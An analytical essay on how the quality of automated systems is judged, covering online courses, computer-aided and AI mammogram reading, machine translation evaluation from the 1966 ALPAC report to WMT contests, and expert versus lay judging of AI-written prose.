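To bring in revenue, all the main MOOC companies had agreed by October 2018 to run online master's degrees for universities, and they had begun charging for material that used to be free. 2U, an established company in the online degree business, bought edX in 2021, and the consultancy Accenture bought Udacity in 2024.

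Coursera is the largest survivor, and it has turned towards employers. In May 2026 it completed a merger with Udemy, which sells courses by independent instructors. Coursera says the combined company has more than 290 million learners. Edgeman (2026), in *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports just over 1.6 million paying subscribers, or about one in 180 learners. Compared with the two companies' combined sales a year earlier, third-quarter sales to individuals fell 9 percent and sales to organisations rose 2 percent. Organisations now bring in more than half of its quarterly revenue of $377 million. The people they train usually have a job already and need a particular skill, so a course without a degree can be good enough for them.

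Georgia Tech is extending the model with an online master's degree in artificial intelligence for working professionals, which it announced in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). A month later, Georgia's public universities reported their highest enrolment ever (Armesto, 2026).

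## Computer-aided reading of mammograms

A woman whose radiologist overlooks a tumour on her mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, may not find out for a year or more, and even then she will seldom learn whether another radiologist would have seen it. Mammogram readings are therefore credence goods, unlike online courses, where students who failed knew that the course had not worked for them. American clinics have bought software to help with the readings since 1998. By 2008 about nine in ten clinics with digital equipment used it, but the largest studies of ordinary practice found that it made readings no more accurate. A newer system based on modern AI has since done well in a randomised trial of 106,000 Swedish women.

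### How to measure a reading

In a screening programme, radiologists examine the mammograms of women who have no symptoms, and either clear each woman until her next appointment or recall her for more tests. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom they recall. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. An interval cancer is one that doctors find between screenings, in a woman whose last mammogram seemed clear. Some were already visible on that mammogram, and others grew afterwards.

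Suppose five of every 1,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The radiologist finds four of the five cancers and also recalls about 100 healthy women, so only one recalled woman in 26 has cancer. Because cancer is rare, a small change in specificity affects far more women than an equal change in sensitivity. Among 20,000 women, raising sensitivity by one point finds one more cancer, while lowering specificity by one point recalls about 200 more healthy women.

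### Software that marked suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searched a digital copy of the mammogram for patterns that might be cancer and marked each one. The radiologist looked at the marks and decided whether any needed further tests. The software was meant to catch tumours that a tired or hurried reader had missed.

Most of the software's marks were false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a laboratory test from 2003, used 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked something on 73 of the 89 normal mammograms. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without the marks. With the marks, they recognised 42 percent of the cancers instead of 32 percent, but also recalled 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17 percent.

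That looks like a fair exchange in a test where a quarter of the women have cancer, but in a real clinic, where perhaps five in 1,000 do, the same changes would find one more cancer among 2,000 women and recall about 140 more healthy women. Neither figure would apply exactly in a clinic, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to find; a radiologist had already missed each of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD in 1998 based on promising studies that also used selected sets of mammograms.

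In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, raised what it paid for CAD. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare's bills and found that the number of screenings with CAD rose from 2.3 million in 2004 to 4.3 million in 2008, or 74 percent of that year's total.

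### Two large studies of ordinary clinics

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They linked 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, to cancer registries. The registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year, including those whose mammograms the radiologist had cleared. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare each facility's results before and after.

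Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and colleagues published a larger study in 2015. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. The table gives both sets of results.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
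| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

At Fenton's seven facilities, radiologists with CAD recalled nearly a third more women and ordered 20 percent more biopsies, but they found cancer at almost the same rate. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because the facilities had only 156 women with cancer after they adopted CAD, but the fall in specificity could not have been. According to the US National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), Fenton and colleagues estimated that each extra cancer CAD helped to find came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

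After the seven facilities adopted CAD, the share of their detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28 to 37 percent. This condition consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cases never become dangerous. CAD was good at spotting the specks of calcium that often accompany these cells, so some of its detections may have led to unnecessary treatment.

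Ferris Hall, who wrote an editorial to accompany the 2007 study, called it the most comprehensive analysis to date and "a substantial hit to this technology", according to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*. Defenders of CAD reasonably objected that most of the mammograms were on film, that all seven facilities used one early product, and that their radiologists had used it for an average of only 18 months.

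Most of these objections do not apply to Lehman's study. All the mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Radiologists using CAD no longer made extra recalls, perhaps because they had learned to ignore false marks, but they still found no more cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83 percent with CAD and 90 percent without. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about that result because it came from a subgroup, and clinics may have used CAD more for difficult cases. But an earlier laboratory study had found that radiologists were more likely to dismiss a visible tumour when the software had not marked it, which would explain the lower sensitivity.

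Old CAD did do well in one large randomised trial. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* that one radiologist using CAD detected virtually the same number of cancers as two radiologists without it. Britain's screening programme, where the trial took place, normally uses two readers, so CAD could save it a radiologist's time. American clinics normally use one reader and had no second reader to replace, so they paid for the software without finding more cancers or reducing their work.

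### Why clinics kept using it

Use of CAD did not fall after 2007. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) reports that 91 percent of digital facilities used CAD in 2008, 90 percent in 2011 and 92 percent in 2016, based on surveys of random samples of clinics. The researchers had expected to find that the negative studies had discouraged clinics from using it.

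By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 for each mammogram with computer-aided detection (CAD), and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. Patients did not see a separate price, and clinics earned money each time they used CAD. Private offices used it for 81 percent of Medicare screenings in 2008 and hospitals for 70 percent, a small difference in the direction one would expect if payment mattered. Payment was probably only part of the cause of the rise in CAD use, because clinics were replacing film with digital equipment in the same years, which made CAD easier to run. FDA approval also reassured buyers that somebody had checked the technology.

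Radiologists could not easily see that CAD wasn't helping. About five in every 1,000 mammograms in Lehman's study came from a woman with cancer. A radiologist who reads 2,000 a year sees about ten such women, and at 85 percent sensitivity misses one or two. If CAD lowered that sensitivity by two points, the radiologist would miss one more cancer every five years, and might never hear about it if the woman went to another hospital. Fenton and colleagues estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms. But when CAD marked a tumour that the radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist knew at once.

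Patients were in an even worse position. A woman recalled because of a false mark usually learned that she was well, and might be grateful that the clinic had been careful. A woman with a missed cancer felt well until symptoms appeared or a later mammogram showed it.

The popularity of CAD is poor evidence that it was good enough, even though the people using it were trained specialists. The 92 percent of clinics that used CAD in 2016 could see its marks and the payments they received for it, but not how many cancers they were missing. Researchers found that out using cancer registries and several hundred thousand mammograms. In a commentary on Lehman's study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying extra for CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

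### The Swedish trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The country has too few breast radiologists to do this comfortably. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether AI could take over part of the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

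The AI, a commercial system named Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, as CAD had, but the saving in work came from the score. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 percent cut in screen reading. If every mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, about 88 percent must have had only one.

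This could save work without missing cancers because the score put most of them into a small group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* ran the same version of the system on past mammograms and found that 87 percent of the cancers detected at screening scored 10. So did 45 percent of the interval cancers, which were in women whom radiologists had cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
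|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancers took longest to count, because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20 percent above the rate with usual reading. The estimated rate was 12 percent lower, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly.

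Gommers and colleagues showed that one radiologist with AI was not much worse than two, and that specificity was unaffected. Their results are not enough to conclude that there were "fewer missed cancer cases", as Lund University announced, or that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said. The gap was 11 cancers among 106,000 women, which is well within what chance would produce. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59), but they reported these counts only as description.

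The rise in sensitivity comes almost entirely from the extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, about six in seven of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Radiologists would have found many of them at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the more hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is more encouraging than the carcinoma in situ that older CAD tended to find, but only a comparison of deaths over many more years could settle the question.

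The Swedish sensitivity figures look lower than the American ones partly because the Swedes counted cancers for two years after a mammogram and the Americans for one. Swedish radiologists also recalled only about one woman in 50.

### Other countries and other uses

Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins Medicine and colleagues tried almost the same version of Transpara in the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. They compared 24,520 women screened after its introduction with 21,630 screened before. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that recalls rose from 12.3 to 12.8 percent and cancers found rose from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000, but neither change was significant. The study was too small to contradict MASAI, since its margin of error on the difference in cancers found was about plus or minus 1.5 per 1,000 and it could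 have missed a gain as large as the Swedish one. But MASAI did not test whether AI helps clinics that already have only one reader, so those that buy it because of the trial would be assuming a benefit.

A non-randomised German study of more than 460,000 women found about 18 percent more cancers with a different AI system, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol. He lists two further randomised trials of Transpara, with 140,000 women in Norway and 400,000 in the United States. In November, Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported on another major trial.

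Some researchers want to go further and leave low-risk mammograms unread. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which no radiologist looked at about two-thirds of the examinations. In Ambinder's data, the AI rated 61 percent of women low-risk, and eight of them, about one in 1,900, had cancers that the radiologists found. To find those eight, the radiologists recalled nearly 1,300 women from the low-risk group. A health service might reasonably decide that reading low-risk mammograms is not worth a radiologist's time, but it would then depend on the software alone for those women.

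### Radiologists who rely on AI

A radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully where it finds nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements both times.

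The researchers chose a set of mammograms on which the AI was often wrong. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. On the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The readers could evidently overrule a false alarm, but when the AI flagged nothing, this seems to have led them to miss tumours that most of them had found alone. On the missed cancers, their rate of eye fixations fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 a second.

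Both results would also appear if the readers had become less willing to recall anybody in the second session. The study can't rule this out, because everyone did the sessions in the same order. It also exaggerates how often the problem would arise. Its AI missed 35 percent of the cancers in the set, while the AI in Ambinder's study missed 15 of the 171 that her radiologists found, or 9 percent, not counting any cancers that both missed. MASAI's results include the harm from misplaced trust, and AI-supported reading still did no worse.

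AI may help less specialised readers most. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists who used an AI workflow raised their detection rate to about that of breast specialists. We can infer little from this about how well they would read without the AI, and MASAI did not test this either.

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. The doctors in one study had each done at least 2,000 examinations. In the three months before they got an AI tool, they found a growth in 28.4 percent of patients, according to Scientific American. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The two groups of patients may have differed, and nobody has run an equivalent study of mammography.

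An AI system can also change after a clinic has learned to trust it. The newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of cancers detected at screening, up from 87 percent, but an update to the software or the X-ray machine could also lower that share. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial that even experienced colleagues might not notice, and recommended that clinics regularly audit their own systems. An audit that counts only the cancers found at screening would give quick results, but it would leave out the ones that everybody missed, which take another two years to count.

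## Machine translation since 1966

Translations, like mammogram readings, are partly credence goods, because people who need a translation usually can't read the original. They can see whether the English is clear, but not whether it is accurate. For more than sixty years, experts have argued over how good computer translation has to be. Those who dismissed it in 1966 were right about the machines of their day. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that a machine had caught up with human translators, but their test was poor at detecting differences between the two. By 2025 judges were scoring the best systems above professional translations in nine of 15 language pairs, though the results still seem to have depended on who the judges were.

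### The ALPAC report

By 1964 three American government agencies had been funding machine translation research for about a decade, mostly to turn Russian scientific papers into English. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee wrote that a translation's quality should fit the needs of whoever asked for it, and that polishing one for a handful of readers wasted time and money. It did not hold machines to the standard of the best human translators.

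The committee's best evidence on quality came from a comprehension test by the American Institutes for Research. People read the same Russian documents in a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's translation system, or that output corrected by an editor. The table compares the two machine versions with the human one.

| | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, corrected |
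|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower | 25% lower | 23% lower |

Readers of raw machine output understood nearly three-quarters as much as readers of a human translation, which might be enough for somebody who only wanted to know whether a paper was relevant. Hutchins (2014), a historian of the field, notes that the early systems met many recipients' need for quick information. But the output was unpleasant to read. Of four systems that translated the same article on space biology, one turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another printed several English words for each difficult Russian one for the reader to choose from.

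Machine translation also cost more than some human translation. The Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including editing, compared with $40 for an in-house government translator and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Russian texts tend to get longer in English, but even if 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the Service's price would be about $21, still far below the Air Force system's. Experts also preferred the Service's translations, which arrived sooner. The Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force's system, largely because it had to wait for editing and production.

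Hutchins summarises the verdict as being that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. It was twice as expensive only in comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service, and was slightly cheaper than the government's own staff.

Human translation was cheap because there were too many translators. The Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and had spent $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. ALPAC saw no reason to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry". Machine translation was therefore worse than human translation and no cheaper, so most buyers had no reason to choose it, as with the technologies that Sood and Tellis followed.

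The committee recommended less money for short-term translation work, though Pierce also asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. According to Hutchins (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The translation company Pangeanic notes that a few projects survived, including one at Wayne State University.

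The funding cut may have delayed progress, but the committee's forecast was modest. The committee said that useful machine translation of general scientific text was not in immediate prospect, and it quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day. Researchers in Canada kept their funding, but after ten years they too had a system that could handle only one kind of text.

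### Weather bulletins in Canada

Canada's government has to publish in English and French, and in the 1970s its Translation Bureau struggled to keep translators on weather forecasts, which were so repetitive that few stayed longer than six months. One translator suggested giving the work to a computer. In May 1975 the Bureau hired a University of Montreal research group to build the system, called METEO, which went into regular use in May 1977.

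The group had found that a grammar for ordinary English needed more rules than a computer of the day could hold in memory (Kittredge, 1981). Weather forecasts use a small vocabulary in a few telegraphic patterns, typically a weather condition, a change and another condition. In a forecast, "heavy" describes rain or snow and hardly ever luggage, so the program could use one meaning.

*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) describes how METEO rejected any sentence that contained an unknown word, an ambiguity or a construction its grammar lacked, and sent it to a translator's screen without a partial translation or a guess. Translators handled these sentences and did not correct METEO's own translations. METEO often rejected a sentence because a forecaster had made a typing error or ignored the format.

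The weather section had about 18,000 words to translate each day. It submitted some 11,000 of them to METEO, which handled about 80 percent without help, or about half the section's total. Computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word, a fraction of what a translator cost. The Bureau extended the French service across the country without hiring anybody, and by the early 1980s all but one of the translators had been there for at least two or three years. Thouin worried that the sentences METEO accepted went out before anybody could reread and correct them, and he thought it unwise to give up that control.

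METEO was good enough for its buyer almost from the start, but it didn't take over the rest of the Bureau's work. Macklovitch (1984) reports that the Bureau translated 276 million words in 1981–82, so METEO's three to three and a half million were little more than 1 percent. In Adner's terms, there was hardly any preference overlap, because a better grammar for weather forecasts did nothing for a reader of parliamentary debates. METEO didn't handle every weather text either. *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation*, a later paper on rebuilding the system with newer methods, notes that people were still translating the weather alerts, the bulletins where a mistake could do the most harm.

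### The 2018 claim of parity

General machine translation improved when researchers stopped writing grammars and had computers learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated. In the mid-2010s neural networks made the output much more fluent. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that judges gave to human and machine translations. The judges were bilingual people recruited online, who scored the sentences one at a time.

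Under this definition, a less sensitive test is easier to pass, because a judge who overlooks errors will find no difference between a translation with them and one without. Two groups of researchers re-examined Microsoft's translations that year to look for what the test might have missed.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the human and machine versions. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole articles than when they saw isolated sentences. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did. Toral's team also noticed that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back into English. The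 evidence for parity disappeared when they looked only at the sentences originally written in Chinese.

Judging sentences one at a time hid the errors, as an invented example shows. A Chinese article introduces a woman named Li Wen who runs a bus company, and the next sentence leaves out the subject, as Chinese often does. On its own, that sentence could mean that he, she or it denied raising fares. The machine writes "He denied raising fares", and a judge who sees only that sentence can't tell that "He" is wrong and gives it full marks. Suppose the machine also calls the firm "City Bus" in one paragraph and "Urban Transit" in another. Each name is a fair translation, so only someone who reads both paragraphs will notice that the name has changed.

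A translator working through the article would avoid both mistakes without thinking about it, so judging sentence by sentence removed a real advantage of the human version. Newspaper readers would benefit from that advantage too, which gave customers the same reason to object as the experts. Later tests suggest that the advantage may have shrunk. Kim (2025) concludes in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* that seeing the rest of the document now seldom changes a judge's opinion of a translation.

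### Crowd workers and professionals

The test sentences came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest with human judges. For years many of these judges were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In some contests they read only the target language and scored each translation by how well it matched a professional's reference translation.

Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google checked these judgements in 2021. They gave professional translators the full documents and leading systems' English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 contest. The professionals highlighted each error, classified it and rated its severity, rather than giving an overall mark, and a formula turned the errors into a score. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers'. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations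 to the machines', while the crowd workers had rated some machines as highly or higher. Some automatic scoring programs also matched the professionals' judgements more closely than the crowd workers did.

A hypothetical scoring scheme deducts five points for a serious error and one for a minor error. A smooth sentence that drops the word "not" would lose five points, so a clumsy but correct sentence with three awkward phrases would score higher. Someone who scores by general impression, without having to look for errors, would probably prefer the smooth one.

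Crowd workers also seem to prefer literal translations, which favours machines. Human translators often restructure sentences, while machines tend to stay close to the source, so machine output resembles other literal translations. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) tested crowd workers on German–English translations from the 2022 contest and confirmed an earlier finding that they mark down human translations that depart from the reference and favour literal machine ones. They may have been following their instructions, since a judge who can't see the German can only tell a free translation from a wrong one by comparing it with the reference.

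### Results by language and type of text

WMT no longer relies on judges of that kind. In the 2025 contest, bilingual judges marked the errors in passages of about 100 words, with the surrounding document in view, then scored each passage from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers chose news articles, social media posts and speech that were difficult to translate, so the scores probably understate how well the systems translate ordinary text. This table gives the results for translation out of English. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows.

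| English into | Judges | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | Experienced translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | Professional translators and linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Selected online workers | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Maasai | Selected online workers | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Bhojpuri | Selected online workers | 92.6 | 94.9 |
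| Ukrainian | Selected online workers | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Czech | One annotator from a university team | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Serbian | Selected online workers | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Chinese | Professional translators and linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | Selected online workers | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Counting four other language pairs, the human translation finished first or joint first in six of 15 in 2025. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human translation was first or joint first in seven of 11 pairs the year before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system in 2025, finishing first or joint first among the machines in 14 of 16 pairs. Google has since released newer models.

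I would not conclude from this that machines now translate better than people in the nine pairs where the human version did not come top. The human version came top in five of the six pairs judged by professional translators, or by teams of translators and linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by online workers or the university team. The languages differed too. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and relatively little text for a system to learn from, so the machines might have lost there whoever was judging. But the pattern is what one would expect if Freitag and colleagues' finding still applied.

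Some of the judging was also weak. Only one person judged English into Czech, and only one judged Czech into German. The two judges for Ukrainian averaged 0.3 seconds per source word, or about 200 words a minute, roughly enough to read one of the two texts once. Where several people scored the same passages, they often disagreed. The correlation between judges was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

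The losing human translations were not the best that people can do. Agencies produced them for the contest, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that they may not have been checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. Still, the machine lead in some languages looks real. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 of the Serbian documents, found many mistakes in the official marking, and still put Gemini clearly ahead of the human version. Passages that the researcher thought exceptionally idiomatic did make up slightly more of the human version, about 4 percent of its words compared with about 3.5 percent of Gemini's.

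Scores varied widely by type of text. The best system into Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, and the scores into Russian were 94.8 and 77.0. Speech was hard partly because the systems usually worked from an automatic transcript that contained errors. The high fiction scores are less impressive than they look, because the English text was a single amateur story that the organisers had not picked for difficulty, and because judges who count errors may give high marks to a translation that has lost the author's voice.

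In some languages the output was barely usable. No Maasai translation, including the human one, scored above 10 out of 100, and systems often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language, instead. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, several systems produced the formal written Arabic used across the region. One of these, the Chinese system Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first for Egyptian Arabic in the automatic scoring, but the judges gave it 3.2. Its developers had trained it to score well on automatic metrics, which may explain why it ranked first on them in nearly every language but lower with human judges.

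Buyers who cannot read the target language could use such programs to choose a translation, but in one test the programs usually missed the best one. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used the 2025 results for Chinese and Russian to give each program eight translations of the same passage, and checked how often it picked the one that people had rated best. Traditional scoring programs succeeded 11 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. General-purpose AI models that compared the translations in pairs did better, with the strongest reaching about 22 percent for Chinese and 37 percent for Russian. These figures probably understate how useful the AI judges are, because choosing among several good translations is harder than spotting a bad one, and the human ratings were themselves unreliable.

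WMT (2026) changed the method again for the 2026 contest, whose results the organisers presented in Budapest in October. Judges were to compare translations side by side, and to see every team's work instead of a selection made by automatic scores. The contest covered 23 language pairs and added small languages such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. It also largely stopped comparing machines with human translators. The organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output when they made the reference translations, and left many language pairs with no human reference at all. In a companion task, WMT describes the references as machine output that people have edited, or that software has selected and reviewed. For sixty years researchers had measured machines against translations that people wrote from scratch, which the organisers of the leading contest now seldom request.

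### Translators' work and pay

Much of commercial translators' work is now post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, and clients usually pay less per word for it than for a new translation. Whether the translator loses money depends on how much faster the work goes. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, earning $250. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, the translator has to edit nearly 4,200 words a day to earn the same amount, which means working two-thirds faster. That might be possible with an easy technical manual, but a badly translated contract may go no faster than a new translation, because the translator has to check every clause against the original.

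ALPAC ran an early trial of post-editing machine translation. Its post-editors took as long as they would have taken to translate the text themselves, yet said they would do the work for less per word. The committee thought this strange. One explanation is that correcting a draft feels like less work than writing one. If so, translators may have been willing to accept lower rates before post-editing saved them any time.

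In 2019 Toral found that post-edited texts were simpler than translations people had made from scratch, and closer to the wording of the source language. Editors correct mistakes but leave dull phrasing alone. This would not hurt a client who wants an accurate manual, but it might hurt an advertiser.

In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of the University of Oxford compared local labour markets across the United States to estimate how Google Translate affected jobs. In places where more people had taken it up, translator employment grew more slowly and employers' demand for foreign-language skills weakened. Unlike typesetting, the translation trade as a whole kept growing for much of the period, so the national total did not reveal the loss, which consists of jobs that would otherwise have existed.

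The comparison can't rule out every other explanation, because places that used Google Translate more may have differed in other ways that affected translators. One such difference would make the effect look smaller, though, since people are likely to use translation software most where they most need other languages, and those places should have had growing work for translators too. The study mostly covers the years before chatbots, when the software was considerably worse.

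In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about generative AI, and translators reported losing work to it more often than illustrators did. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how many translators are affected. It is better evidence that book translators, whose work had seemed the safest in the trade, were losing work too.

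### Where people still translate

Bad machine translations used to be easy to recognise. A reader who came across "maritime piglets" knew to check the rest of the article. Current systems write fluently even when they are wrong, and most will translate whatever they receive, whereas METEO rejected sentences it could not handle. Readers now get fewer mistakes but much less warning of them. This matters little to a tourist reading a menu, but a good deal to a patient whose translated discharge instructions say to take a drug twice a day when the doctor wrote once every two days.

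Regulators have responded by requiring a qualified person in the process, much as they can set a minimum quality in other markets where buyers can't judge quality. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under which health providers that use machine translation for critical documents must have a qualified human translator review the output. American immigration authorities require a translator to certify that the translation of a foreign document is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate it. This certification is meant to make somebody answerable if the translation is false, and has little to do with whether that person translates better than Gemini.

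Other work stays with people because the machines are still weak at it. Kocmi and colleagues report that in specialised tests in 2025, even the best systems struggled with non-standard writing, technical terms and grammatical gender. For languages like Maasai, a buyer may have no alternative to machine translation, and the scores suggest that good human translation is also hard to find. In Icelandic, the best system scored ten points below the human translator in 2025. That was higher than the score for the human translation into Russian, but the two languages had different judges, so their scores are not comparable. An Icelander who only wants the gist of an English article probably has a good enough translation already, but an Icelandic publisher does not.

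## AI prose and pictures before expert and lay judges

A checker can compare a translation with the original text, but a short story or an illustration has no original, so a judge can only say whether it is good. In a 2025 blind comparison, researchers asked trained writers and ordinary readers to choose between AI and human prose. The trained writers strongly preferred human work to chatbot prose written from a prompt, while the ordinary readers leaned towards the chatbot. When the researchers trained a model further on one author's books, both groups preferred the AI prose.

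### Trained readers and general readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. For each passage they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

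Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage in random order. Some chose the better-written one, while others also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain. Together the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

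The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which sound more extreme than the preferences they describe. If readers pick the AI's passage in 74 of 100 pairs, the odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, for the AI and 26 to 74, or about 0.35, for the human. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. The table gives shares instead of ratios. The shares for ordinary prompting are calculated from the published ratios using this arithmetic.

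| Readers and question | Ordinary prompting: odds ratio | Chose the AI | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained, closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
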